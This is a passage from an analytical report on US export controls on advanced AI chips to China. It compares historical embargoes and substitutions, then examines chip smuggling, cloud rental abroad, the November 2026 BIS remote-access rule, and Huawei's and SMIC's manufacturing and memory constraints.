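| Transistors instead of vacuum tubes | Philco S-2000, 1958 | M-220, late 1964 | About 6 years |
| Integrated circuits (chips) in a medium-sized computer | RCA Spectra 70/45, late 1965 | First successful Soviet use, 1972–73 | About 7 years |
| First models of the System/360 type | IBM System/360, 1964–65 | ES-1020, 1972 | 7 to 8 years |
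| Medium-sized System/360 model | IBM 360/50, 1965 | East German ES-1040, by early 1974 | 8 to 9 years |
| Main memory made of chips | IBM System/370, 1971 | ES-1035, expected in late 1980 | About 9 years |

These dates show when each type of machine appeared, but not how many machines worked. The CIA put the overall lag in general-purpose computers at about seven years in the mid-1970s. It predicted that in the late 1980s the Soviets would be using computers comparable to Western models of the early 1970s, a lag of around 15 years.

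In chips, by contrast, American officials thought the Soviets were catching up. The Soviets copied Intel's 8080A microprocessor, which puts a computer's central processor on one chip, and called their version the KR580IK80A. According to the 1985 report, the overall Soviet lag in microelectronics fell from 10–12 years in the mid-1970s to 4–6 years, largely because of the Western equipment the Soviets had acquired.

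Both trends could be real, because a country can get better at making chips without getting better at building and supporting large computers. But the 1985 report was also an argument for tighter controls, and that argument was stronger if the Soviets were catching up quickly. The report also predicted that the gap would widen again as chips grew more complex, because Soviet engineers would have to trace hundreds of thousands of connections to copy a chip and then master the steps for making it.

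### The embargo or the planned economy

Goodman attributes most of the Soviet lag to the planned economy and to choices made in Moscow. He argues that the military had the resources to get better transistor computers before 1964 if it had wanted them badly enough. Moscow's travel restrictions also kept Soviet engineers away from Western colleagues who could have taught them a good deal. The strongest evidence for domestic causes is in software and maintenance. The Soviets took years to get IBM's programs working even after obtaining them, and the embargo doesn't explain why a Soviet factory took a year to repair a Soviet computer.

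Japanese companies also built machines around IBM's designs and did very well, so copying in itself was not the problem. But they worked in a market economy and faced no embargo, so their success can't show which difference mattered more.

The embargo more plausibly explains the lag in chips. Before Ryad, the Soviets had tried to copy the System/360 in a series called ASVT and failed, partly because their circuits were not good enough. The ES-1050's problems also began with chip manufacturing. If 2,500 pieces of Western equipment did halve the lag in microelectronics, a lack of such equipment had been holding the industry back, and a tighter embargo would have held it back for longer. But even the 1985 report attributes the continuing Soviet need for Western technology to weak incentives, rigid bureaucracy, secrecy and isolation, which it calls "endemic" to the Soviet system.

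In a University of Maryland thesis, Cappiello describes the transfer of technology from West to East in the 1960s as both "unprecedented" and "unreliable". An unreliable supply can do damage even when a lot gets through, because a factory can't plan around equipment or spare parts that may not arrive.

The planned economy and the embargo also made each other worse. A Western company that can't buy a component looks for another supplier or changes its design, but a Soviet factory had to use the suppliers its planners had chosen. A manager who tried something new also risked missing his targets.

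### What the rest of the Eastern bloc shows

Other communist countries had planned economies too, but some had much more contact with the West. East German engineers could draw on West German technology. Hungary based one Ryad model, the ES-1010, on a French computer that was a licensed version of an American one. Poland had a line of computers derived from British designs, and Romania looked to France for technology.

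The Soviet bloc countries with more contact with the West often did better. The East German ES-1040 ran an unmodified IBM operating system, and the CIA's analysts judged its circuit boards and connectors close or equal to Western quality. East Germany also had the first of the later Ryad models to use chips for main memory. Hungary came closest to its targets for printers, storage and similar equipment, while the Soviet Union may have done worst. Goodman thought some of these countries had more computing capability per person than the Soviet Union, and that contact with the West was one of the most important reasons.

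This suggests that access to Western technology and engineers helped even under central planning. The comparison doesn't measure the embargo's effect, because CoCom also restricted exports to these countries, and they differed from the Soviet Union in size and industrial skills. Even with better access, the ES-1040 came eight or nine years after the IBM model it most resembled. The comparison also lacks a market economy under embargo, which would be a closer parallel to the private companies among China's chipmakers and AI developers.

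## Other embargoes and the substitutes they produced

While Soviet computers stayed years behind IBM's, other countries replaced a foreign product within a few years of losing access to it. Germany did this with nitrates in the First World War, the United States with rubber in the Second, India with a supercomputer around 1990 and China with supercomputer processors in 2016. In most of these cases, work on the substitute had begun before the embargo. People remember these cases because the substitutes worked, so the examples probably make substitution look easier than it usually is.

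### German nitrates, 1914 to 1918

Explosives factories need nitric acid, which before 1914 they made mainly from sodium nitrate mined in Chile. Farmers used the same nitrate as fertiliser. *Nitrogen, Novel High-Pressure Chemistry, and the German War Effort (1900-1918)* (Travis, 2015) cites a German newspaper account that Chilean nitrate supplied 116,000 of the 222,500 tons of nitrogen Germany consumed in 1913. Germany got no more after a British fleet won control of the route in December 1914. Germany's share of Chile's exports fell from 33% in 1913 to zero in 1915, according to *Nitrate* (Bastias Saavedra, 2014).

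German chemists knew how to make nitrates from air before the blockade, although the discovery is usually attributed to it. Fritz Haber's laboratory demonstrated the key step in 1909, combining nitrogen and hydrogen into ammonia at very high pressure. Only about 5% of the gas reacted on each pass over the catalyst, so the plant had to remove the ammonia and recirculate the rest. Engineers at the chemical company BASF spent four years making this work on an industrial scale, testing more than 2,000 catalysts and redesigning the reactor after hydrogen made its steel walls brittle. Their factory at Oppau opened in September 1913, eleven months before the war. A plant in the Ruhr had been turning ammonia into nitric acid since 1908.

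BASF began making concentrated nitric acid in May 1915, five months after the supply from Chile stopped. Replacing the full volume took much longer. By early 1917 the Oppau factory was making 250 tons of ammonia a day, up from 20 at its opening. That amounts to 74,000 tons of nitrogen a year, about two-thirds of what Chile had supplied. A second factory, at Leuna, shipped its first ammonia in April 1917, eleven months after construction began, and by the end of the war the two factories were making 650 tons a day. Jones (1920), in *Nitrogen*, puts the process's 1918 output at 215,000 short tons of nitrogen. That is almost exactly a full year's output at 650 tons of ammonia a day, so it is probably a peak rate rather than the amount Germany made.

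In the meantime Germany relied on an older process, which makes a compound called cyanamide by heating calcium carbide in nitrogen. It used far more electricity, but several factories already ran it. Even in 1918 the Hoechst company, which got much of its ammonia from cyanamide, made 375 tons of nitric acid a day, compared with BASF's 140. The German army had also captured a stock of Chilean nitrate at Antwerp. Jones puts the stock at 400,000 tons, about half a year of Germany's peacetime imports, while Travis says only that it exceeded 20,000 tons, which would be ten days' worth.

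The government gave BASF six million marks towards expanding Oppau and later subsidised Leuna. Jones says the expansion was fast because the Germans had working plants and knew every technical detail. Britain and the United States had neither advantage, but they could still buy nitrate from Chile, so they had less reason to hurry. When the war ended, Britain had laid little more than the foundations of its first Haber plant, and the roughly $100 million worth of nitrogen plants that the US government had built went idle.

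Germany needed more and more nitric acid as the war went on, but the acid itself did not change. Once German factories could make enough of it, they did not also have to match an improving product from Chile.

### American rubber, 1942 to 1945

The United States lost 97% of its natural rubber supply when Japan conquered Southeast Asia in early 1942, according to Field (2026), *The World War II US Rubber Famine*. The country had consumed 781,000 long tons in 1941, and its stockpile peaked in April 1942 at 634,000 long tons, less than ten months' supply at that rate.

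The chemistry behind the synthetic rubber programme that followed was already well understood, which is one reason Field disagrees with the historians who often call the programme a miracle. The main product, GR-S, combined butadiene and styrene. German companies already made it under another name, and Standard Oil of New Jersey claimed the American rights through a patent agreement with the German firm IG Farben. American factories already made styrene commercially, but not butadiene, which had no other commercial use.

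The government had a plan for butadiene plants by November 1940. The official in charge of federal lending cancelled it three months later to avoid spending public money on "expensive plants", and his agency claimed to have enough natural rubber for three years. Construction had not begun on any butadiene plant when Japan attacked Pearl Harbor, and the first opened in April 1943. Production of GR-S rose from 3,721 tons in 1942 to 182,259 in 1943 and 670,268 in 1944, according to the polymer-science teaching site PSLC. The 1943 figure was less than half what the government had planned.

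Much of the delay came from the choice of process. Standard Oil favoured making butadiene from petroleum, which would be cheaper in the long run but relied on untested methods. Plants that used alcohol were simpler to build. The Rubber Survey Committee, appointed by President Roosevelt in 1942, called for more alcohol production near the grain-growing states. By June 1944 the alcohol-based plants had supplied about three-quarters of all butadiene made.

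Synthetic rubber was also an imperfect substitute. Manufacturers had to blend it with natural rubber in almost every product, and some products, such as aircraft tyres, needed natural rubber alone. Blends took up to a third more labour to process. In 1944 synthetic rubber piled up unused while the stock of natural rubber fell to 94,000 tons. The elasticity of substitution, used earlier for compute and labour, was low once manufacturers had replaced most of the natural rubber, so making more synthetic could not remove the need for the rest.

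Other substitutes mostly failed. Guayule, a desert shrub that produces good rubber, takes four years to mature, and farmers ploughed under most of the crop before it could yield much. Latin America's wild rubber trees supplied 26,200 tons in 1943, against a forecast of 60,000.

The programme's 51 plants cost about $700 million to build and $2 million a day to run, or more than $2 billion in total over two years. Field calculates that buying and storing the same amount of natural rubber before the war would have cost $780 million. Time's *Rubber Toward a Triumph*, written during the war, puts the price of synthetic rubber at 36 cents a pound, compared with a peacetime average of about 10 cents for natural rubber. The government paid because it had no choice and because natural rubber, like nitric acid, was not improving in the meantime.

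### India's PARAM, 1988 to 1991

In the mid-1980s India tried to buy an American supercomputer for weather forecasting. *Supercomputing in India*, a slide deck from C-DAC, the Indian agency that built the replacement, says the United States denied the sale. *Delayed delivery obsoleted SN1205 before delivery* (2021) instead says India agreed to buy the machine, then grew tired of fighting with licensing officials in Washington over the purchase. Accounts also differ on whether the machine was a Cray X-MP or the newer Y-MP.

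The Indian government set up C-DAC in 1988 with $10 million, about the price of the Cray. Its goal was to build a computer with a peak speed of one gigaflop, or a billion calculations a second. Cray's machines of the time relied on a few very fast processors, whereas C-DAC's design, called PARAM, divided the work among many ordinary ones. C-DAC delivered the first model, the PARAM 8000, in July 1991, after 300 person-years of work.

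The 2021 account describes a later PARAM as 28 times as powerful as the Cray, a figure popularly applied to the PARAM 8000. Peak speeds also overstate the performance of computers like the PARAM, whose many processors reach their combined peak only on work that divides evenly among them.

India built its own supercomputers with imported chips. C-DAC's 1992 model used processors from Intel and the British firm Inmos. Later models used Sun and IBM processors, and C-DAC designed its own communications chip but had it made abroad, according to Computerworld's *India agency offers build-to-order supercomputer*. The programme worked because the controls covered powerful computers but not their components. BIS added a density test to its chip rules in 2023 to close a similar gap for AI chips.

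By the time India had a gigaflop computer, other countries' machines had become faster. C-DAC soon judged its own computers underpowered. In 1998 it unveiled the PARAM 10000, which Down To Earth's *Giga hit or mega flop?* (1998) ranked as the second-fastest computer in Asia. It ran at 100 gigaflops, a hundred times the goal set ten years earlier.

### China's Sunway TaihuLight, 2016

In 2015 the US government stopped Intel from supplying processors to upgrade China's Tianhe-2, then the world's fastest supercomputer. In June 2016 another Chinese machine, Sunway TaihuLight, took first place using Chinese processors. According to TOP500's *Highlights* (2016), it reached 93 petaflops on the standard Linpack test. That was nearly three times Tianhe-2's speed.

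TaihuLight appeared about a year after the Intel ban, but its processors had a much longer history. TOP500's *China Tops Supercomputer Rankings with New 93-Petaflop Machine* explains that the organisation that built TaihuLight had already deployed a supercomputer called BlueLight in 2011, using a third-generation Chinese processor. That chip had a peak speed of about 140 gigaflops. TaihuLight's peak of 125,400,000 gigaflops, divided among its 40,960 processors, comes to about 3,060 each, which is some 22 times as fast after five years. This work was under way before the Intel ban, though the ban may have given Chinese officials another reason to fund it.

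The TaihuLight project cost about $270 million, including the building, research and software, according to Rupp (2016). A government that wanted one machine could afford this. AI companies need far more chips than TaihuLight used, and the three that had approval to buy H200s could order more than 400,000, about ten times as many. Each of TaihuLight's processors had 32 gigabytes of DDR3, an ordinary type of memory much slower than the high-bandwidth memory beside an AI chip.

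TaihuLight lost first place to an American machine in 2018. Its builders may have upgraded it with a newer Chinese processor in 2021, but Lockwood, in *Sunway TaihuLight*, is unsure whether they built a separate computer instead.

### Conditions for fast substitution, and AI chips

Five conditions seem to separate fast substitution from slow. Four successes cannot prove that all five are necessary, and India and China succeeded without the fifth.

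| Condition | German nitrates | US rubber | PARAM | TaihuLight | AI chips in China since 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A known target | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, for the design |
| Existing research | A working factory | Known chemistry | Processors on sale abroad | Earlier Chinese processors | Yes |
| Tolerance of high cost | Yes | Yes | Hardly needed | Yes | The state more than companies |
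| Access to production equipment | Yes | Yes, but scarce | Bought the chips instead | Yes | Restricted |
| A frontier that stands still | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |

The first two conditions largely hold for AI chips. Nvidia publishes the speed and memory of its products, so Chinese designers know what performance they have to match and that it is achievable. Huawei and other Chinese companies were designing AI processors before the 2022 controls. Still, the Soviet engineers who followed IBM also had a known target, and they could not learn from it how to manufacture the machines reliably.

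A government can accept expensive chips for the sake of security, as the United States accepted expensive rubber. But a company that competes with American rivals to sell AI services has to recover the cost of slower chips and the extra electricity they use, unless the state subsidises it or shuts those rivals out of its market.

AI chips differ most from the four cases in access to production equipment. BASF could design its own compressors and reactors, and when the war cut off Russian platinum, the usual catalyst for making nitric acid, its chemists already had an iron-based one. India bought its processors abroad. After the 2015 ban on Intel's processors, Chinese chip plants could still buy much of their equipment from foreign suppliers. The controls on AI chips also cover chipmaking equipment and high-bandwidth memory, so a Chinese company may have a good design but be unable to make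 enough working chips from it.

Nvidia also moved from the generation that includes the H200 to Blackwell while Chinese companies were still trying to match the earlier chips. Developers' demand for compute has grown even faster. If demand kept doubling every six months, as it did for notable models in Sastry and colleagues' data, then by the time a developer had spent three years assembling enough chips for today's largest training run, the leaders would be using 64 times as much compute.

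That matters most to a developer trying to match the newest models. An army that wants to run an existing open-weight model needs a fixed amount of computing power, which enough older or slower chips can supply.

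## Smuggled chips and computing rented abroad

A Chinese developer can still train on restricted Nvidia chips that were in China before the restriction began, that smugglers bring in, or that it rents in a foreign data centre. These are the same chips its American rivals use, so each one does the work of a chip the developer would otherwise have bought. The developer is limited by how many chips it can get, what they cost and how long it can keep using them.

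### Old stock and diverted shipments

Each new rule has left Chinese developers with chips that Nvidia sold lawfully under the previous one. Nvidia could sell the H800 to China until October 2023, and the Chinese developer DeepSeek used 2,048 of them to train V3, the model it released in December 2024. Stockpiled chips stay as fast as they were, but they supply a shrinking share of the computing power a leading model needs. Still, Paul Triolo of the consulting firm DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group told the American broadcaster VOA in late 2026 that China's ability to train larger models depends partly on how much computing power developers can get from existing Nvidia chips.

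In a typical diversion, a company in a country where the sale is lawful misstates who will use the chips, which then go to China, sometimes through several more companies. Trade statistics are suggestive but can't measure this. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) notes that Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became regular top-ten importers of advanced AI chips as the controls on China tightened. But many of those chips stayed in data centres there, which rented computing power to Chinese customers.

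The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated in 2025 that smugglers had brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China during 2024, with a central estimate of 140,000. The center, which was arguing for stronger enforcement, based the estimate on press reports and other indirect evidence, so the range is wide. If the central figure is right, the smuggled chips could together have repeated DeepSeek-V3's training run in less than a day, but they were spread among many buyers.

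Prosecutions account for far fewer chips. In December 2025 the US Justice Department announced that a Texas company and its owner had pleaded guilty in a scheme to export at least $160 million worth of Nvidia H100s and H200s. In February 2025 Singapore charged three men with fraud, accusing them of misleading suppliers about where servers that the government valued at about $390 million would end up. At $30,000 to $40,000 a chip, the two cases together would involve 14,000 to 18,000 chips, roughly a tenth of the think tank's central estimate for a single year.

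Megaspeed, a Singapore company that leased access to Nvidia chips to Chinese customers, reportedly dealt in much larger sums. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) cites reports of $12 billion in deals between Megaspeed and Nvidia, and says some of the chips may have gone to China. At $40,000 a chip, $12 billion would buy 300,000 chips. According to Engadget's *NVIDIA reportedly halts AI chip shipments to Southeast Asia*, the Justice Department is investigating whether Megaspeed broke export rules, and in November 2026 the Commerce Department added the company to the Entity List. The main open question is how many of its chips reached China, if any. Renting out chips kept abroad is a separate route from smuggling, and many lawyers thought it was legal at the time.

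Some of the newest chips seem to have reached Chinese users. Tom's Hardware's *New US rules aim to close loophole, restrict Chinese firms' remote access* reports that Nvidia B300s, which belong to the unapproved Blackwell generation, turned up in a data centre used by China Telecom, a state-owned operator. The article doesn't give the number of chips.

### Renting instead of importing

Chinese companies began renting computing power early. CSIS's *Insight into the U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Update* describes how iFlyTek, a Chinese AI company on the Entity List, reached Nvidia A100s through cloud providers and other third parties. BIS had long told cloud companies that its export rules did not cover selling computing power, because this was a service and nothing was shipped to the user. In 2023 it restricted exports of chips "for an entity" with headquarters in China, but did not expressly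 say whether this included chips that such a company rented.

Renting had a clear advantage over smuggling. According to National Law Review, companies had little reason to divert chips into China when they could apparently sell computing power there legally. Renters could also use Blackwell chips and, unlike importers, did not need Beijing's approval. But they depended on a data centre that could cut them off at any time.

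The volume of rented computing is harder to estimate than the volume of smuggled chips, because the data centre owns the chips and usually keeps its customers' names confidential. Nvidia booked $104 billion of revenue through its Singapore subsidiary in 2025, up 72% in a year, according to CNA's *Nvidia halts chip shipments to Southeast Asia*, a republished *Financial Times* report. This figure can't serve as an estimate of rented volume, because it includes some sales to Taiwan and China and leaves out chips rented elsewhere. American cloud companies also run data centres in the region.

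Reliance on rented chips varies widely between developers. Triolo told VOA that Moonshot and Alibaba depend more on overseas data centres, while other Chinese developers train on a mixture of Nvidia and domestic hardware. The US government accused Moonshot in July 2026 of using Nvidia chips at a facility in Thailand, and CNBC reported in November that the company had also sought access in Europe, according to Hindustan Times' *Nvidia chip sellers seek buyers after US tightens China remote-access rules*.

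### The rule of 19 November 2026

BIS released the remote-access rule on 16 November 2026, and it took effect three days later. It is an interim final rule, so BIS put it into force without waiting for public comments, which it is accepting until 19 January 2027.

Under the rule, a supplier needs a licence to send advanced AI chips, or servers containing them, to a data centre if it knows the data centre will give companies from restricted countries access to more than 12 million aggregate TPP (the sum of the TPP ratings of all the chips involved). A company counts as being from a restricted country if it or its ultimate parent is headquartered in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) lists 24 such countries, including China, Russia and Iran. Data centres run by American companies are not exempt,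 according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026).

BIS anticipated several ways around the threshold. If an operator splits a customer's chips among sites that share resources and balance workloads as one system, the rule counts these "linked data centres" together. A Chinese company cannot use a foreign intermediary either, because the rule also covers a customer outside the restricted countries that trains models for a Chinese company or provides models to it. If a data centre starts serving Chinese companies on this scale after receiving its chips, BIS treats the change of use as a new transfer that needs a licence.

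Suppliers have to obtain information about how the data centre checks its customers, including who owns or controls them. If the data centre can't or won't provide it, BIS presumes that the supplier knows about a prohibited use unless the supplier resolves the doubt before shipping.

A separate provision requires a licence for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whatever their use. BIS considers the risk of diversion in these countries higher than normal. Recipients with an American headquarters or ultimate parent are exempt as long as the supplier reports the shipments every month. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) adds that a similar requirement now applies to the United Arab Emirates, with an exception for preapproved companies.

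Data centres may serve Chinese companies without a licence if the chips are used only for a commercial recommender system, which is software that ranks products or chooses the next video. The supplier must report the arrangement to BIS. Systems that generate text, images or software don't qualify. Katten points out that the rule's introduction seems to contradict the exception, because it lets operators serving recommender systems continue for 90 days but then requires a licence.

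BIS will review licence applications case by case, a more lenient standard than the presumption of denial that still applies to most direct sales to China. Data centres that provided this much computing power before the rule must obtain a licence by 17 February 2027 to continue, according to BIS guidance of 1 December reported by VOA. The rule also formally repealed the AI Diffusion Rule, including its control on model weights.

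### What 12 million TPP can train

An Nvidia H100 performs about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second. Multiplying that by 8 gives a TPP of about 15,800, so the threshold works out as follows:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 chips

The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) gives TechCrunch's figure of about 750. DeepSeek reported that V3's training took 2.788 million chip-hours on H800s, which have the same processing performance as H100s but slower connections between chips. On 750 chips, that run would take:

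2,788,000 ÷ 750 ≈ 3,717 hours ≈ 155 days

DeepSeek's own 2,048 chips could complete V3's final training run in about 57 days. A Chinese company renting chips abroad could repeat that run in about five months without the data centre needing a licence under the new threshold. During that time it would have no rented chips left for experiments or customers, and DeepSeek's figure excludes the research that came before the final run.

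Current flagship models take far more computing to train. Training V3 took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, judging by its size and the amount of text it learned from. The research group Epoch AI estimated that xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, took about 5 × 10²⁶, or roughly 150 times as many. At V3's efficiency, 750 H100s would need more than 60 years to train Grok 4. Leading developers rarely publish their training compute, so the estimate could be well off, but even if it is five times too high, the run would take more than a decade.

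Renting newer chips wouldn't help much, because the limit is on total performance. If each chip had twice the H100's TPP, a company could rent only half as many. Better training methods would help, since the rule limits how much computing power a company can use at one time, not what it can train with that power. The rule also doesn't limit how long a company can use the chips, so 750 of them remain useful for small experiments and for adapting or running an existing model.

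The threshold is less than half of what the AI Diffusion Rule would have let companies export without a licence as a low-volume order, according to WilmerHale. It may also be lower than it looks, because lawyers describe it differently. Katten advises data centres to track the computing power they allocate to each group of related customers, but WilmerHale describes a count of the access that covered companies receive at a data centre, which could mean adding together the access of all those companies. In that case, ten unrelated Chinese customers with 80 H100s each would take a data centre over the limit, although none could train a large model on its share.

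### Suppliers and Asian data centres

Suppliers reacted within days, and some went further than the rule requires. Nvidia told Dell, Supermicro and other server makers to stop shipping its servers to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia, three unnamed sources told the *Financial Times* in a report republished by CNA. The sources did not know whether the halt was temporary. Before the rule, Nvidia had said it would not sell to customers that rented more than half their chips to Chinese companies. Sellers now told "neoclouds", companies that specialise in renting out AI chips, to drop Chinese customers altogether if they wanted to keep buying, according to a CNBC report relayed in Singh's *Nvidia chip sellers warn neoclouds against serving Chinese firms*.

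The halt also hit data centres that had not yet opened. Aolani, a Singapore cloud company, had planned to lease advanced computing power to TikTok's owner, ByteDance. Two sources told the *Financial Times* that some of Aolani's bankers had stopped issuing credit worth about $500 million and that ByteDance might drop the deal.

Owners soon began looking for other customers. Jack Duhamel, who runs the AI hardware marketplace GPU Mart, told CNBC that sellers had discussed deals for thousands of B300s since the announcement. Ronit Jain, head of Liquid Compute, a New York start-up building an exchange for computing power, said that Asian data centres with spare capacity were trying to sell it to American buyers. The price of a B300 on his company's index fell from $7.72 an hour at the end of October to $7.19 in late November, according to The Business Times' *Asia data centres sound out US clients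 to replace China demand*.

Both men run businesses that could gain from such deals. The 7% fall is also weak evidence of a glut, since Jain said prices had already started falling in October, before the rule came out. A B300 still cost $7.19 to rent, 58% more than a year earlier. With demand this strong, data centres that have lost Chinese customers may find new ones fairly quickly, which would make it easier for them to comply.

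Malaysia's government promised to comply but did not know whom the rule affected. It was waiting for official word from Washington before notifying 117 approved data centre projects, according to Malaysiakini's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, probes alleged re-exports* (2026). On 1 December the trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, asked the United States for a list of the companies importing Nvidia's AI chips. "We do not even know who is importing these chips," he told Parliament, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia chip buyer list to enforce curbs*.

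### Enforcement

Johari's admission matters because the rule depends on data centres knowing their customers. Malaysia introduced rules on the export and transit of American AI chips in July 2026 and plans to make data centres declare how many controlled chips they import. But operators have not had to disclose their customers before, and most have signed confidentiality agreements. Some only provide the building, power and cooling for another company's servers and may not know who ultimately uses them, according to an analyst in The Straits Times' *Not all data centres need to declare GPUs under new US rule* (2026).

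The recommender exception will be especially hard to enforce. The same chips can switch from ranking videos to training a language model within a day, and someone looking at the building from outside would see no difference. BIS will have to rely mainly on the supplier's report and the customer's assurances.

The rule's legal authority is also in doubt. BIS had supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would give it power over rented computing. The House passed the bill on 12 January 2026, according to Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs*, but the Senate had not passed it when the rule came out. WilmerHale therefore questions whether BIS may impose every part of the rule. The weakest part is probably the requirement that data centres get a licence to keep serving existing customers, since WilmerHale notes that the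 rule does not identify which prohibition they would break without one. Requiring licences for new shipments of chips is a much more familiar use of BIS's powers.

BIS also says that rentals have needed a licence since 2023 if the chips were "for" a Chinese company, which it takes to mean that the company bought them or used more than half of a data centre's computing power. It advises anyone who broke this requirement to report themselves. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) calls such claims about past deployments "contestable". Operators who disagree with BIS might not report themselves, which would leave it with less information about existing rentals.

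These objections are serious, but they may understate the pressure that BIS can apply through suppliers. A data-centre operator that wants Nvidia's next generation of chips can't risk losing its supplier, and Nvidia and the server makers have too much at stake to ship to a customer they can't vouch for. The Commerce Department has also threatened import restrictions against countries that tolerate evasion. Pressure through suppliers works best on companies that expect to buy more chips. An operator that already has all the chips it wants has less to lose, as does a shell company set up for a single purchase.

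Closing the rental route could also make smuggling more attractive. Chinese companies that rented because it was easy and apparently legal still want the chips, and some may now pay more to have them smuggled into China. It is too early for evidence of this.

### The cost to other countries

Southeast Asian countries bear much of the cost of a restriction aimed at China. In the worst case modelled by CIMB, a Malaysian bank, the rule would take 0.19 percentage points off Malaysia's economic growth in 2027, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia talks with US on AI chip curbs, tightens controls*. This case assumes that the rule would disrupt data centres for six months and postpone a quarter of the capacity under construction. The loss would be noticeable but modest for an economy growing at around 5% a year. The investment at risk is larger. Data centre and cloud projects made up 123.5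 billion ringgit of the 350.4 billion that Malaysia approved in the first nine months of 2026, though many of these projects have nothing to do with Chinese AI developers.

The burden falls unevenly because American-owned companies don't need the new country licence. A Malaysian cloud company with no Chinese customers must apply to the US government for chips that an American-owned competitor in Malaysia can import with a monthly report from its supplier. BIS will also judge the Malaysian company's application partly by how well its government enforces export controls, which the company can do little about. One cloud executive told the *Financial Times* that nobody knew how to apply for permission to keep serving existing customers, even though the 90 days had begun. BIS issued its guidance on 1 December, twelve days into that period.

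## Chips made in China

Foreign governments can block chip shipments and cloud contracts, but to limit the chips made inside China, they have to restrict the equipment, memory and manufacturing services that Chinese chipmakers buy abroad. Huawei, the telecoms equipment company, is the largest Chinese designer of AI chips. Its AI chips are called Ascend. In September 2026 Epoch AI estimated that Huawei would make about 1.5 million Ascend chips that year, which together would have less than 4% of the computing power of Nvidia's output.

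### Design and fabrication

The controls do little to stop Chinese companies from designing AI chips. Huawei, Cambricon, Biren, Baidu and Alibaba all design them. But US rules bar TSMC and other foreign plants from making advanced AI chips for these companies, as McGuire explains in *China's AI Chip Deficit*, a Council on Foreign Relations analysis that argues for keeping the controls.

Huawei got around this for a while. In 2024 it bought roughly $500 million of TSMC wafers through an intermediary, Sophgo, according to Epoch AI. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384* puts the number of dies (single pieces of silicon cut from a wafer) that TSMC supplied at 2.9 million. Huawei's best chip of 2025, the Ascend 910C, contains two dies. Analysts who took a 910C apart found TSMC dies and South Korean memory, so some of the "Chinese" chips of that period consisted largely of foreign parts.

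In September 2025, SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* predicted that the TSMC dies would run out within nine months. Once they do, Huawei has to rely on SMIC, China's leading foundry (a company that makes chips designed by others). SMIC has developed its manufacturing processes partly with engineers hired from foreign chipmakers.

The finest circuits require lithography machines that print with extreme-ultraviolet light, and export controls keep those machines out of China. SMIC uses older deep-ultraviolet machines, whose longer wavelength prints coarser lines, and compensates by printing a single layer in several passes. Each extra pass takes time, costs money and can go wrong. SMIC's best process in mass production, N+3, fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, about half the 224 million on the TSMC process Nvidia uses for its newest chips. Epoch AI expects TSMC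 to stay about twice as dense through 2030. *Huawei Kirin 9030 shows SMIC's 7nm gains and ongoing efficiency gap* (Lee, 2026) reports that a teardown of a Huawei phone chip made on N+3 showed progress on density but a significant gap in efficiency.

A designer can make up for larger transistors with a larger die, but a larger die is more likely to contain a defect. If defects are spread evenly, the share of dies that work is:

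Y = e^(−D × A)

D is the number of defects per unit of area and A is the area of the die. In an illustration, Epoch AI assumes that 70% of 137 mm² phone dies work. At the same defect density, only 12% of 800 mm² dies would. The formula gives 18% for the 910C's dies, which are about 665 mm², and 35% for the roughly 400 mm² dies of its successor, the Ascend 950. These figures depend on the assumed 70%, but they show why Huawei would shrink its dies when it moved production from TSMC to SMIC, even though each die then performs less computation.

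Analysts disagree about how much SMIC can make. SemiAnalysis conservatively estimated its advanced capacity at 45,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025, rising to 60,000 in 2026, and thought Huawei's Ascend chips needed at most 20,000. It concluded that SMIC would no longer constrain Huawei. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue* describes a plan to raise capacity fivefold to 100,000 wafers over two years, which implies a starting point of only 20,000. Liang and Li (2026), in *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity*, treat SMIC's capacity as a more immediate constraint than chip design. SMIC could be making enough for Huawei but not for the smaller designers.

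Huawei is building three chip plants whose combined output would exceed SMIC's on comparable lines, according to a *Financial Times* report relayed by Geopolitechs. SMIC continues to buy foreign equipment and chemicals. So far, the equipment controls have limited how small SMIC can make chip features more than how many wafers it can process.

### High-bandwidth memory

The December 2024 controls stop the three leading suppliers of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), Samsung, SK hynix and Micron, from selling it to China. Chinese companies had stockpiled about 13 million stacks in the preceding months. Epoch AI assumes that Huawei got 80% of them and would use up its share in 2026.

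The main Chinese substitute comes from CXMT, the country's largest maker of ordinary computer memory. Tom's Hardware's *The state of China's memory industry in 2026* reports that only 20% to 30% of CXMT's most advanced high-bandwidth memory (HBM) parts work, compared with about 70% at SK hynix. In tests, the working parts performed more like SK hynix's previous generation. CXMT planned only limited production of this type by the end of 2026. Much of this information is based on anonymous reporting.

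The shortage led Huawei to split the Ascend 950 into two versions. When a model answers a question, it first processes the whole prompt. This stage, called prefill, consists mostly of arithmetic. The model then writes the answer piece by piece, a stage called decode. During decode, the chip must repeatedly read the model's weights from memory, so speed depends largely on memory bandwidth. Huawei sells the 950PR for prefill and the 950DT, which has two and a half times the bandwidth, for decode and training.

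Huawei says it designs its own HBM but doesn't name the manufacturer. Epoch AI suspects that the 950PR uses something closer to LPDDR, the cheaper memory found in phones, because the chip has only half the 910C's bandwidth and a purported photograph shows the memory too far from the dies to be HBM. Tom's Hardware lists a 950PR card with 112 gigabytes of HBM.

Chinese chipmakers raised prices by up to 50% within two months as memory became more expensive, according to CNews' *Китай в полтора раза поднял цены на чипы для ИИ* (2026). Inc. Russia reports that Huawei raised the price of the 950DT by 60%, blaming a lack of components.

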